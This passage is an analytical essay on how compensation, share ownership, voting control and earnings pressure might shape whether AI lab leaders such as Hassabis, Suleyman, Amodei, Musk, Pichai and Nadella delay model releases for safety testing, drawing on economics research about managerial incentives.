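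An award of Isomorphic stock would give Hassabis a financial interest in something other than the next Gemini release. If he held $50 million of Isomorphic stock and $50 million of Alphabet stock, and a delay to Gemini cut Alphabet's share price by 4%, he would lose $2 million, half as much as if he held the whole $100 million in Alphabet. The delay might also hurt Isomorphic if its scientists rely on Gemini, but drug trials take years, so a wait of a few months would hardly affect them.

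### Answering to one person

As chief executives, Pichai and Nadella have to satisfy their boards and the stock market, and they answer analysts' questions every quarter. The head of an AI division mainly has to satisfy the chief executive, which can be a relief. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis was asked whether he felt pressed to make money through advertising, as OpenAI was starting to do. He replied that DeepMind felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions", according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*.

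But the chief executive controls computing power, which a division head needs most. Hassabis told Fortune that even Google did not have enough for two frontier projects, which was one reason it merged its two AI laboratories under him in 2023. Microsoft warns investors that it may change how it allocates scarce capacity among its own projects and its customers.

Suppose Suleyman's team stops a training run for three months to investigate a dangerous capability. Microsoft's cloud customers are waiting for chips, so Nadella rents the idle ones to them. When the investigation ends, Suleyman has to ask for the chips back, and by then Nadella may prefer the rental income. Nadella would not face this problem if he ordered the pause himself, because he decides where the chips go. A division head can therefore lose more from a delay than the company does.

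Suleyman's position is also weak because Microsoft can sell OpenAI's models while it waits for his. Nadella may ask why the company needs Suleyman's models at all, and the surest way to answer is to release a good one. Kavukcuoglu doesn't have to prove that Google needs Gemini, but Pichai will notice any delay.

Division heads hear what investors think anyway. In the same interview Hassabis said with some satisfaction that outsiders were beginning to notice the laboratory's progress, and he mentioned Wall Street and the share price. Six months later he gave up the chief executive's post in a reorganisation that, Nolan reported, followed delays to models and a series of senior departures. Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026) presented the change as a promotion. There is no evidence that safety work caused the delays or that Pichai was punishing anybody, but Kavukcuoglu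 might still conclude that a late model is risky for the person in charge of it.

This can also favour caution. If Pichai or Nadella wants a dangerous capability investigated properly, a division head pleases his superior by investigating it. A division head is likely to be about as careful as he thinks his superior wants him to be, unless he has strong reasons of his own.

### Working for the next employer

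People also work to impress whoever might hire or fund them later, a motive economists call career concerns. Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems*, first published in 1982, gave the idea its standard form. In his model, nobody knows how able a manager is, including the manager. Each result depends on ability, effort and luck, and employers see only the result. They base the manager's next salary on how able they think he is, so he works hard even without a bonus. Employers expect this effort and allow for it when judging his ability, so if he slackened, they would mistake his lower results for lower ability.

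In the simplest version of the model, the weight that employers give to the latest result is

weight = 1 / (r + n + 1)

where n is the number of earlier results they have seen and r is the number of results that their first impression was worth. Suppose r is 1 and a manager's latest result falls 22 points short of what employers expected. If it is his first result, the weight is 1/2 and their estimate of his ability drops by 11 points. If they have already seen nine results, the weight is 1/11 and the estimate drops by only 2.

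A disappointing year therefore does less harm to an established leader's reputation. Hassabis has a Nobel Prize and a record that includes AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. One late Gemini model would hardly change anyone's opinion of him as a scientist. Kavukcuoglu is well known to other researchers but new to the top job, so his first few models will affect his reputation more. Suleyman has led companies for years but has only a short record of building frontier models at Microsoft.

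Holmström also showed that the pressure lasts if ability changes over time, because old results are then weaker evidence of current ability. This fits AI rather well, since skill at building game-playing systems in 2016 may not be the skill that matters in 2027. Even Hassabis's reputation as a leader of model development could therefore fade.

Whether the pressure favours speed or caution depends on what future employers and investors can see. They can see a model's release date and test scores, but not the accident that a delay prevented. They also cannot distinguish a laboratory that is holding back a powerful model from one that failed to build it. This favours speed, but they would also see a public disaster, so a leader who expects to be blamed for one has a selfish reason to be careful.

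Blame also depends on what rivals do. The economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) that managers copy one another because being wrong alone damages a manager's reputation more than making the same mistake as others. A laboratory head who delays a release while rivals go ahead looks timid or incompetent if his fears prove groundless. If he releases when they do and something goes wrong, he can say the whole field made the same mistake.

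Suleyman's proposal for coordination between laboratories would reduce this problem. Herrera reported that it would involve telling third parties how capable each company's models are. A respected outsider could then confirm that a laboratory had a strong model and chose to wait. This would protect the reputation of any leader, including Suleyman, who delayed for good reasons. If the third parties shared what they were told, the proposal would also suit a company whose models were behind, because it would learn more about its rivals than they learned about it.

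Both men could probably raise money for a new company, as Suleyman did with Inflection, so the threat of dismissal is weaker for them than for most employees. For the same reason, they may also want to impress investors, who are more likely to fund someone known for successful models than someone known for restraint.

### Science, rivalry and fear

Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, interviewed Hassabis for more than 30 hours and spoke to about 100 other people for a biography, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). He concluded that Hassabis's main motive is scientific discovery, according to *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026). Mallaby said this on a stage in London with Hassabis sitting next to him, where it would have been awkward to criticize him. But Hassabis's conduct supports the conclusion. DeepMind predicted the structures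 of about 200 million proteins and put them in a free public database, which more than 3 million researchers now use.

Scientific motives don't necessarily make a leader cautious. Hassabis sold DeepMind to speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. If he believes that AGI will help to cure diseases, each year of delay means more deaths, and he may feel this more strongly than any loss of salary. But a scientist's pride in careful work can encourage caution. Researchers lose standing if they announce a result that they haven't checked, and the habit of checking can make them reluctant to release a model that they don't understand.

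Hassabis is also intensely competitive. When OpenAI released ChatGPT before Google had a rival product, he responded, "This is war." Mallaby told Axios that critics usually accuse Hassabis of wanting so badly to beat his rivals, and to deliver AI himself, that DeepMind's mission suffers. Mallaby added that such drive is typical of successful founders. If so, it doesn't disappear when a founder becomes an employee. Hassabis says he still acts like a co-founder, and he and Suleyman once spent three years trying to take DeepMind out of Google. A salaried leader may therefore be about as competitive as a founder-owner.

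His concern about the danger appears sincere too. He told the London audience that he had a "gnawing feeling" about something much bigger than the commercial race, which was getting AGI "safely over the line for humanity". He added that he was only one of several leaders, alongside the Chinese laboratories. A person who fears the technology can decide to hurry instead of slowing down, because the safest course seems to be building it before somebody less careful does.

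Suleyman has also warned about AI while building it. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, he argued that containing powerful technologies such as AI was one of the great problems of the age. He was running Inflection when the book came out, and he has since taken charge of Microsoft's attempt to build superintelligence. He may think that a careful builder has more influence than a critic. That argument is also convenient for anyone who wants to build the technology anyway, and how much each reason matters to him can't be determined from his published statements.

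### What a secret contract hides

Hassabis and Suleyman very probably hold a lot of their employers' stock. But knowing the total would not be enough to tell how their pay affects a decision about safety, because that also depends on the conditions attached to the pay. For example, two division heads might each expect $20 million. The first holds $20 million of restricted stock, so a three-month delay that lowers the share price by 2% costs her $400,000. The second gets $20 million only if his model is released by the end of December. If the same delay makes him miss that deadline, he loses the full $20 million, 50 times as much as she does.

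Nobody outside the companies knows which of these contracts is closer to the real ones. Either man could have a bonus for reaching first place on a benchmark or for completing safety tests. Outsiders also don't know when their stock vests or what they would keep if they resigned over a release. It would therefore be wrong to argue that Suleyman is rushing because Microsoft pays him to, or that Hassabis can be careful because he is rich.

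Shareholders can't see these contracts, so they can't correct a bad one, and their advisory vote on pay covers only the named executive officers. Alphabet and Microsoft could fix part of this by publishing the conditions attached to Hassabis's and Suleyman's awards while keeping the amounts private. That would at least show whether anyone loses money by asking for another month of tests.

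## What founders own and what a price fall costs each leader

Musk's and Amodei's finances are easier to study than Hassabis's and Suleyman's because SpaceX and Anthropic had to publish ownership tables before they listed in 2026. Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft publish similar tables every year. The tables show each leader's share of the company and of the votes.

| Leader and company | Economic stake | Voting power | Value of holding | Date of shareholding | Share price used |
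|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, SpaceX (including xAI) | 36%, or 46% with performance shares he hasn't earned | 82% | $643bn, or $819bn with those shares | May 2026, adjusted for the listing | $135, June 2026 |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | About 13.5% | About 61% | About $220bn | 2025 | About $650, March 2026 |
| Amodei, Anthropic | 1.3% | One of seven partners who share 50.1% | $19.7bn | November 2026 | $83, November 2026 |
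| Pichai, Alphabet | About 0.02% | Under 0.01% | About $720m | Mid-2025 | About $300, March 2026 |
| Nadella, Microsoft | About 0.01% | About 0.01% | About $420m | September 2025 | About $530, October 2026 |
| Altman, OpenAI | None directly | None | None directly | February 2026 | Not listed |

The figures for Zuckerberg, Pichai and Nadella are rounded, and later sales and awards will have changed them a little. The values leave out unvested stock, except where the table mentions Musk's performance shares.

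Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI, and his salary was only about $76,000, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in June, so even a 1% stake would have been worth $8.5 billion. He does have some indirect interests. For example, he invested early in Cerebras, a chip company that sells computing power to OpenAI, so trouble at OpenAI could hurt that investment.

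OpenAI sent regulators a confidential draft of its listing documents in June. Fox Business' *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* reported that the company had not settled on a date and had said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". If OpenAI gives Altman stock before it lists, it will have to disclose that in the public version.

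### Ten votes a share

Musk's figures come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed nine days before its shares began trading. He had about 850 million Class A shares, with one vote each, and 5.2 billion Class B shares, with ten votes each. Trusts he controls hold some of these shares. SpaceX calculated that he would have 82.4% of the votes after the listing. The filing's ownership table gives 84.4% because it also counts 350 million shares that he has options to buy and uses a smaller total for outstanding Class B shares.

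About 1.3 billion of the Class B shares are a performance award that Musk will earn only if SpaceX meets certain conditions. He can already vote these shares, which carry about a fifth of all the votes in the company. Pichai and Nadella can't vote their performance stock until they receive the shares. Musk would still control SpaceX without the award, with about 78% of the votes.

A simple formula shows how little of a company a founder needs to own. Suppose the founder holds a fraction x of the company in ten-vote shares, and everyone else holds one-vote shares. The founder's share of the votes is then

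votes = 10x / (10x + 1 − x)

With Zuckerberg's 13.5%, the formula gives 61% of the votes. A founder can outvote everyone else with more than 1/11 of the company (about 9.1%). Musk could sell most of his SpaceX shares and still control the company.

However, a Class B share generally turns into an ordinary Class A share when its owner sells it, so Musk permanently gives up nine votes with each one he sells. If he needed cash, he would probably sell his Class A shares first. The extra votes therefore give him a reason to keep a large part of his fortune in SpaceX.

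### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Amodei owns much less of his company than Musk or Zuckerberg. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts his holding at the end of September at 240.6 million shares, or about 1.4% of Anthropic. The other six co-founders had almost the same number each, and the seven together held about 10%. Each sold about 3.4 million shares at $83 in the listing, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). The sale left Amodei with about 237 million shares, and because Anthropic also issued new shares, his stake is now about 1.3%.

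That percentage is "fully diluted", meaning it counts stock the company has promised but not yet issued. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, put Anthropic's value at $1.27 trillion when the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day. That implies only about 13 billion shares, presumably because the valuation leaves out promised stock. On that count, Amodei owns about 1.8%.

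Even with ten votes per share, seven people who together owned 10% of the company would have held only a slim majority of the votes, and they would have lost it after selling or giving away a little more stock. Anthropic instead created five classes of stock, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

The public buys Class A shares, which each carry one vote and an equal claim on Anthropic's value. Class N shares have the same claim but ordinarily no vote, and they belong mostly to business partners, including Amazon and Google. Google can therefore make a lot of money from Anthropic, ordinarily without having any say in how Amodei runs it. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share if its owner sells it to an unrelated buyer.

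The founders' control comes from Class F, a single share owned by the Founder LLC, a limited liability company whose only members at first are the seven co-founders. Class F has no claim on profits, but it always carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, even if more shares are issued. All the Class A shares together carry the other 49.9%. If investors put forward a proposal on executive pay, for example, the founders can decide the vote when they agree, even if every other investor opposes them.

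If a majority of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while 70% of the Class A votes are in favour, then 70% of the Class F votes also count in favour and the proposal passes with 70% of the total. Amodei therefore needs at least three of the other six founders to agree with him for the founders' vote to go his way. If the founders deadlock, investors decide, so the founders have a strong reason to settle their differences before a vote.

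Founders can also lose control by leaving. Class F disappears if the number of original founders in the LLC stays below three of the seven for 90 days, and Class A holders would then have all the general votes. Giving away stock has much less effect. Lichtenberg noted that a co-founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over Class F. If all seven did so, they would own about 0.2% of the company and still control 50.1% of the votes. Musk would need to keep about 9% of SpaceX for a majority of its votes.

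### The trust and the employees

The founders' vote doesn't extend to most of the board. Anthropic issued its Long-Term Benefit Trust one Class T share, which lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust could fill four of the seven seats in early October. The general vote, in which Class F has 50.1%, decides the remaining directors.

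Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company, so they shouldn't lose money if its share price falls. Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty in late October. The trustees are experienced, but none made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged the trust a good governance body rather than a safety body.

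Class E gives employees other than the co-founders a limited vote and, like Class F and Class T, has no economic value. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

According to Cameron, the employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion promised or restricted shares. A 10% fall from the $83 offer price would cost them about $24 billion in total, roughly 12 times Amodei's loss. This gives the people who can overrule the trustees a large financial reason to watch the share price, which the trustees can ignore when they choose directors.

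In its filing, Anthropic defended the founders' vote by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). This may be right, since a hostile shareholder could otherwise press Anthropic to cut its safety work. But the same vote would protect the founders if they cut that work themselves, and the trust would then be the main check on them.

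### The founders above Pichai

Pichai is an employee of a company controlled by its founders. Larry Page and Sergey Brin gave up their executive posts at Alphabet in 2019 but stayed on the board. Alphabet has Class A shares with one vote, Class B shares with ten and Class C shares with none. Page and Brin own most of Class B, which together gave them about 52% of all votes in 2025. That is enough to win a shareholder vote if they agree, but neither has a majority alone, so the other shareholders can decide the vote if they disagree.

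The two men's Class B shares make up only about 6% of Alphabet's stock. They also own many Class C shares, which add to their wealth but not their votes. At $300 a share, a 10% fall would cost them about $22 billion on their Class B shares alone, some 300 times what Pichai would lose on the stock he owns. So the people at the top of Alphabet care more about its value than his modest stake suggests. The founders can also wait for the price to recover, because no investor can outvote them.

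Brin has used his influence to push for speed. He returned to work on Gemini after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and in a February 2025 memo he told the team that the final race to AGI had begun and recommended working 60 hours a week. The memo doesn't show that he would overrule a safety decision, but Pichai and Kavukcuoglu presumably know that he wants to move fast.

Nadella has no such owners above him. Microsoft's largest investors are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, each with less than a tenth of the stock. Co-founder Bill Gates left the board in 2020 and has sold or given away most of his shares.

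This difference makes Alphabet useful for separating the effects of being an employee from those of founder control. Pichai is paid as an employee, like Nadella, but works under founders with special voting rights, as Meta's managers do. If Alphabet handled dangerous models much as Microsoft did and Meta handled them differently, the leader's status as an employee would seem to matter more, but founder control would be the better explanation if Alphabet behaved more like Meta. Three companies are too few to settle the question, and their businesses differ in many other ways.

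### Dollars lost for every $1,000

The economists Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy proposed a simple way to measure a chief executive's financial incentive in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives* (1990). Pay-performance sensitivity is the change in the executive's personal wealth when the company's value changes by $1,000. For the shares that a leader already owns, it is

sensitivity = $1,000 × (leader's shares / all shares)

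An executive who owns 2% of a company loses $20 for every $1,000 the company loses in value. Jensen and Murphy studied large American companies from 1974 to 1986 and found that executives lost an average of $3.25 per $1,000. Most of this came from shares the executives owned, and the rest from changes in pay and the chance of dismissal. Jensen and Murphy thought it was too little to make executives behave like owners.

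If the share price falls 10%, a leader loses a tenth of the price on each share they own. Amodei has 237.3 million shares at $83 each, so he would lose $8.30 per share, or about $1.97 billion in total.

| Leader | Loss per $1,000 of company value | Loss from a 10% price fall | Approximate share of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | $364 | $64bn | 7% |
| Zuckerberg | $135 | $22bn | More than 9% |
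| Amodei, today | $13 | $2.0bn | Nearly 10% |
| Amodei, after giving away 80% | $2.70 | $0.4bn | About 9% |
| Pichai | $0.20 | $72m | 5% |
| Nadella | $0.11 | $42m | 4% |
| Altman | None directly | None directly | None directly |

These figures leave out unvested stock. Musk would lose another $18 billion on his performance shares if he went on to earn them. Pichai's outstanding Alphabet stock awards would lose about $18 million at the grant price, and more if the fall also lowered Alphabet's rank against other companies. Nadella also has unvested performance stock.

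A salaried leader's future pay can outweigh his loss from a 10% fall in the share price. Pichai's target pay is about $130 million a year, so he would earn back a $72 million loss in less than seven months. Nadella would need about six months at his latest reported pay. Keeping the job is therefore worth more to either man than avoiding the price fall, which should worry him most if it makes dismissal more likely. Amodei, by contrast, received nearly $18 million in 2025, according to Ya Libnan, and would need more than a century at that rate to earn back a $2 billion loss.

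The loss per $1,000 and the loss from a 10% fall suit different safety decisions, for reasons George Baker and Brian Hall explained in *CEO Incentives and Firm Size* (2004). If a decision costs a company a fixed number of dollars whatever its size, the right measure of the leader's incentive is the fraction of the company they own, which determines the loss per $1,000. If a decision changes the company's value by a percentage, the right measure is the dollar value of the leader's shares, which determines the loss from a 10% fall.

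If each leader's company spent $1 billion on extra safety tests and its value fell by the same amount, Musk would lose $364 million, Zuckerberg $135 million, Amodei $13 million, Pichai about $200,000 and Nadella about $110,000. Pichai and Nadella therefore have almost no personal financial reason to refuse such spending, although they still have to justify it to their boards.

Delaying an important model is more likely to change a company's value in proportion to its size, because a larger company usually has more sales at risk, so the 10% column is the better guide here. Pichai and Nadella still lose far less than the founders, but most people would notice a loss of $72 million or $42 million.

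However, a delay wouldn't lower every company's share price equally. Anthropic sells little except AI, while SpaceX also launches rockets and runs a satellite internet service. When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, the deal valued xAI at $250 billion, one fifth of the combined company's $1.25 trillion. If a delay removed 10% of the value of each company's AI business, Anthropic's price would fall by about 10% and SpaceX's by about 2%. Amodei would lose $2 billion and Musk $13 billion, but Musk's loss would be a much smaller share of what he owns. Alphabet and Microsoft also have large older businesses, so one late model is less likely to cause a 10% fall there than at Anthropic.

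### Losses as a share of wealth

Musk would lose the most dollars in a 10% price fall, but Amodei and Zuckerberg would lose a larger share of their fortunes because more of their wealth is in one company. Musk also owned about a fifth of Tesla in November 2025, according to SpaceX's filing. That stake was worth about $260 billion at Tesla's early 2026 value of roughly $1.3 trillion. His SpaceX shares then made up about 70% of the two holdings combined, so a 10% fall in SpaceX would cost him about 7% of their total value.

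Musk's Tesla stake probably protects him less than this suggests. Many investors buy shares in both companies because they believe in him, so a disaster at xAI that damaged his reputation could lower both share prices. If Tesla's shares also fell by 10%, his combined holdings would lose 10% of their value.

Pichai has diversified by selling stock regularly. Bloomberg estimated in July 2025 that he was worth a little over $1 billion, with less than half in Alphabet shares. The share price then rose by more than half, which brought the proportion to about 50%. A 10% fall in the price would therefore cost him around 5% of his wealth. Nadella has also sold much of his stock, and press estimates of his wealth are a little above $1 billion. These figures are rough because neither man publishes his other investments.

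Whether the dollar ranking or the percentage ranking is more informative depends on what the leaders want money for. None of them would have to live differently after a 10% fall, so a loss may matter to them mostly as a loss of status or of money for future projects. If Musk wants to pay for a settlement on Mars, for example, the dollar loss matters more than the percentage. The percentage is more useful for someone who wants to protect a comfortable life, but Pichai and Nadella could lose all their company stock and still be very rich.

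### Lock-ups and the 80% pledge

Amodei can't diversify much yet. Companies that list usually have their insiders sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time. Novaknown reported that Anthropic's founders can sell 29% of their shares about 180 days after the listing, in mid-May 2027. Amodei's 29% is about 69 million shares, worth $5.7 billion at the offer price. A fall in the share price would not affect the $280 million he has already received, but that is less than 2% of his fortune.

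The lock-up makes short-lived falls less important to Amodei. Anthropic's shares first traded publicly at $111.50 and closed at $81.91 three trading days later, on 24 November, so each founder lost about $7 billion on paper. By 4 December the price was about 45% above the $83 offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Amodei's holding was then worth more than $28 billion, but he couldn't have sold on either date.

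The lock-up could also affect the timing of a delay. If Amodei held back a model in December 2026 and the share price recovered by spring, he would lose nothing when he could sell. A delay in April 2027 might lower the price just as the lock-up ended. He could wait longer before selling, so he would be under less pressure than if he had to sell by a fixed date, but some of his employees may be less willing to wait. They can sell another 35% of their locked-up shares after Anthropic reports its results for 2026.

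The founders have promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock. If Amodei did so now, he would keep about 47 million shares, worth $3.9 billion at the offer price. A 10% fall in the share price would then cost him $394 million. His loss for each $1,000 fall in the company's value would drop to $2.70, below the average that Jensen and Murphy found among ordinary chief executives. But nearly all his remaining wealth would still be in Anthropic, so he would still lose about 9% of that wealth.

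He still owns most of those shares. In September he had put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose money the donor helps to direct. These were about 2% of the shares he could vote, and he kept the right to vote the donated shares. Such promises can take effect slowly. In 2015 Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, pledged to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lifetimes, and a decade later he still owned about 13.5% of the company.

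Someone who plans to give money away may also care about losing it. If Anthropic's price fell by 10% before Amodei kept his pledge, his causes would receive about $1.6 billion less. He might mind this less than a personal loss, or more if he thought the money would save lives. A founder who hoped to spend the money on making AI safer could even see a high share price as good for safety, and so resist a costly delay.

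## How market expectations press on AI decisions

A share price can fall after a company reports higher profits, because investors compare the results with what they expected. Analysts at banks and research firms forecast each listed company's revenue and profit every quarter, and the average forecast is usually the standard for comparison. If analysts expect profit of $2.00 a share and the company reports $1.95, some investors who paid a price that assumed $2.00 will sell, even if profit is 15% higher than a year earlier. In one extreme case, eBay's shares fell 22% after its profit for the last quarter of 2004 missed the forecast by a single cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

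A price fall reduces the value of the chief executive's stock and makes staff more expensive. A company that offers an engineer $1 million in stock has to promise 10,000 shares at $100 each, but 11,111 if the price falls to $90. Existing employees' unvested shares are also worth 10% less, which makes a rival's offer more attractive. Further departures would have hurt Google badly in 2026. Nolan reported that it had already lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led the work on Gemini, to OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, to Anthropic. A chief executive who keeps missing forecasts may also lose the directors' confidence.

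Even a short safety delay can make a company miss the market's revenue expectations for a quarter. If it postpones a model from mid-March to May, most of the sales it would have made in March may move to the second quarter, so first-quarter revenue falls short even though the year's revenue barely changes.

### Why informed investors don't remove the pressure

Jeremy Stein showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) that managers may skip worthwhile work to raise this year's profit even if investors can work out what they did, in which case the higher profit shouldn't raise the share price.

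A hypothetical software company would normally earn $100 million this year. Its managers can report $105 million by skipping safety tests, but repairs will then cost $7 million next year. Investors can't see whether the tests were done, but they know that managers in this position usually skip them. When the company reports $105 million, they correctly conclude that its underlying profit is $100 million.

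Suppose a more careful manager runs the tests and reports $100 million. Investors assume that she skipped them too, put the underlying profit at $95 million and mark down the shares. To avoid this, she skips the tests as well. Investors expect this, so the share price ends up correct, but the company has lost $2 million.

Stein's model also shows how much managers will sacrifice. For one more dollar of profit now, they will give up as much as

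cost = (1 + r) / (1 − s) × (1 + s × a / r)

dollars of next year's profit. Here r is the yearly return that investors require, s is the fraction of their own shares that managers will soon sell, and a is the fraction of a profit surprise that investors expect to last. If r is 10% and the managers won't sell any shares, they stop at $1.10, which is also right for a long-term owner. If they will sell 5% of their shares and investors expect a fifth of any surprise to last, they will give up as much as $1.27. If investors expect four fifths to last, the figure is $1.62.

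This applies even if managers don't sell shares, because a takeover threat, pay linked to the share price or a need to raise money by issuing stock has a similar effect.

In the model, managers cut spending that investors can't observe. Stein expected them to cut factories and equipment least, because company accounts report that spending clearly. By the same logic, managers are more likely to cut safety testing than data centres. Microsoft reported a single figure of $35.6 billion for research and development in fiscal 2026, which covers salaries, AI training, outside contractors and much else. Investors couldn't tell from that figure whether the company had halved its safety testing.

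However, cutting $100 million of tests would add only about one cent to Microsoft's yearly earnings of $17.95 a share. A company of this size is much more tempted to cut tests to save time than to save money, because a late model can delay billions of dollars in sales.

### What managers say and do

Many finance chiefs admit to the behaviour Stein described. *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers. Of these, 78% said they would give up some of the company's value for smoother profits. To meet a profit target, 80% said their company might cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said it might delay a new project even at a small loss of value.

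The survey also asked executives how likely they would be to start a project that would return 16% a year at a company whose capital cost 12%, which made the project worth doing. Analysts expected the company to report profit of $1.90 a share. If the company could start the project and still report $1.90, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average. If the project would reduce profit to $1.80, the average fell to 59%, and to 51% among executives at technology companies.

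Companies that gave analysts a lot of guidance about future results were also less willing to start the project, at 56% against 64% for those that gave little. Microsoft forecasts the next quarter's revenue for each business segment, while Alphabet doesn't forecast earnings. If the survey is a good guide, Nadella faces more of this pressure than Pichai.

About 77% of the executives said that a manager's reputation outside the company was a reason to meet targets, while only 40% mentioned employees' bonuses. One told the researchers, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." This fits the position of Pichai and Nadella, who would lose more from dismissal than from a 10% fall in the share price.

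Only about one in ten of the executives approached took part, and the questions were hypothetical. But people seldom exaggerate their willingness to damage their own company, so the true figures could well be higher.

In *Equity Vesting and Investment*, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016) studied what companies did when their chief executives cared most about the current share price. They identified those periods by the dates on which the executives' stock awards vested. Boards usually set vesting dates years ahead, so the dates are unlikely to reflect the company's current prospects. The data covered 26,724 quarters of individual chief executives' tenures, using vesting records from 2006 to 2010.

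When one standard deviation more of a chief executive's stock vested in a quarter, growth in research and capital spending slowed by 11% of the average investment rate, or about $1.8 million a year at the median company. Chief executives also sold more stock in those quarters, and their companies were more likely to issue optimistic forecasts. The slowdown might have come from cutting wasteful projects, but Edmans and colleagues found no sign that the companies were becoming more efficient in other ways.

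The effect was modest and generally weaker at larger companies. Pichai's restricted stock also vests in equal monthly portions, so no quarter stands out until his first performance shares fall due after 2027. The end of the Anthropic founders' lock-up in May 2027 is closer to the situation the study examined.

### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

Cutting safety can hurt people other than shareholders, who bear most of the harm from research cuts. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared US workplace injury records with analysts' forecasts. Their data included 35,350 yearly records from 2002 to 2011, from workplaces owned by 868 companies.

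According to OHS Insider, about one worker in 24 suffered an injury or illness at companies that just met or narrowly beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed or comfortably beat them. The first rate is about 12% higher. After allowing for other differences between companies and periods, the researchers put the gap at 5% to 15%.

Companies that narrowly meet a forecast are most likely to have strained to do it. Caskey and Ozel found that the extra injuries at these companies went together with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision. Companies that beat forecasts comfortably had fewer injuries. This is evidence against the explanation that a busy year raised both profits and injuries, because those companies should then have had even more injuries.

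The link was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Managers seem to neglect safety less when accidents are expensive for the company. This is discouraging for AI, because a developer may never pay for harm to strangers. The pattern also suggests that governments, which buy a lot of AI, could help by refusing to buy from developers that ignore their own safety frameworks.

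Analysts can also make companies safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts followed, especially where internal oversight was weak. Managers of those companies were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Both effects are possible, since analysts could encourage care in most years while managers are still tempted to cut corners when a forecast is just within reach. Analysts might do some good by asking Pichai whether Google had finished its tests before a launch, but asking only for the launch date adds to the pressure.

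### Listed companies against private ones

These studies compare listed companies with one another, so they can't show whether private companies behave better. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, used confidential accounting data to match listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry. The private companies increased their fixed assets by 6.8% of total assets a year, and the listed ones by 3.7%. Private companies' investment also responded about four times as strongly to sales growth, a sign of new opportunities.

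The gap between private and listed companies in how strongly they responded to new opportunities was wider in industries where share prices reacted strongly to earnings news, as we would expect if short-term pressure caused it. But the largest tenth of listed companies responded even more strongly than the private companies did, and Alphabet and Microsoft are among the largest companies in that group.

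The data also left out research spending, which matters a great deal in AI. *Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) used US tax returns, which include it. It found that listed companies spent roughly 50% more on research, relative to their assets, than similar private companies, and about the same on physical capital. An earlier version, *The Long and Short of It* (2018), reported that companies shifted investment towards research after listing and away from it after going private.

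A stock market listing probably doesn't make a large technology company neglect research, but it may affect the kind of research the company does. *Innovation Strategy of Private Firms* found that listed companies' patents relied more on existing knowledge and were less exploratory than those of private companies. It attributed much of the difference to the shorter horizons of stock market investors. In AI, those shorter horizons could favour improving the next model over slower work on understanding how models behave.

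### Faster release or lower spending

Investors have reacted strongly to AI news, but they haven't always pushed in the same direction.

| Date | Company | News | Share price that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2023 | Alphabet | Error in a Bard advertisement | Down about 8% |
| 30 October 2025 | Meta | Higher spending plans and a large tax charge | Down 11% |
| 30 October 2025 | Alphabet | Higher spending plans and strong results | Up about 2.5% |
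| 29 January 2026 | Microsoft | Record spending and slightly slower cloud growth | Down 10% |
| 29 January 2026 | Meta | Spending plan of $115bn to $135bn for 2026 | Up 10% |
| 5 February 2026 | Alphabet | Spending plan of $175bn to $185bn for 2026 | Little changed after an early fall |

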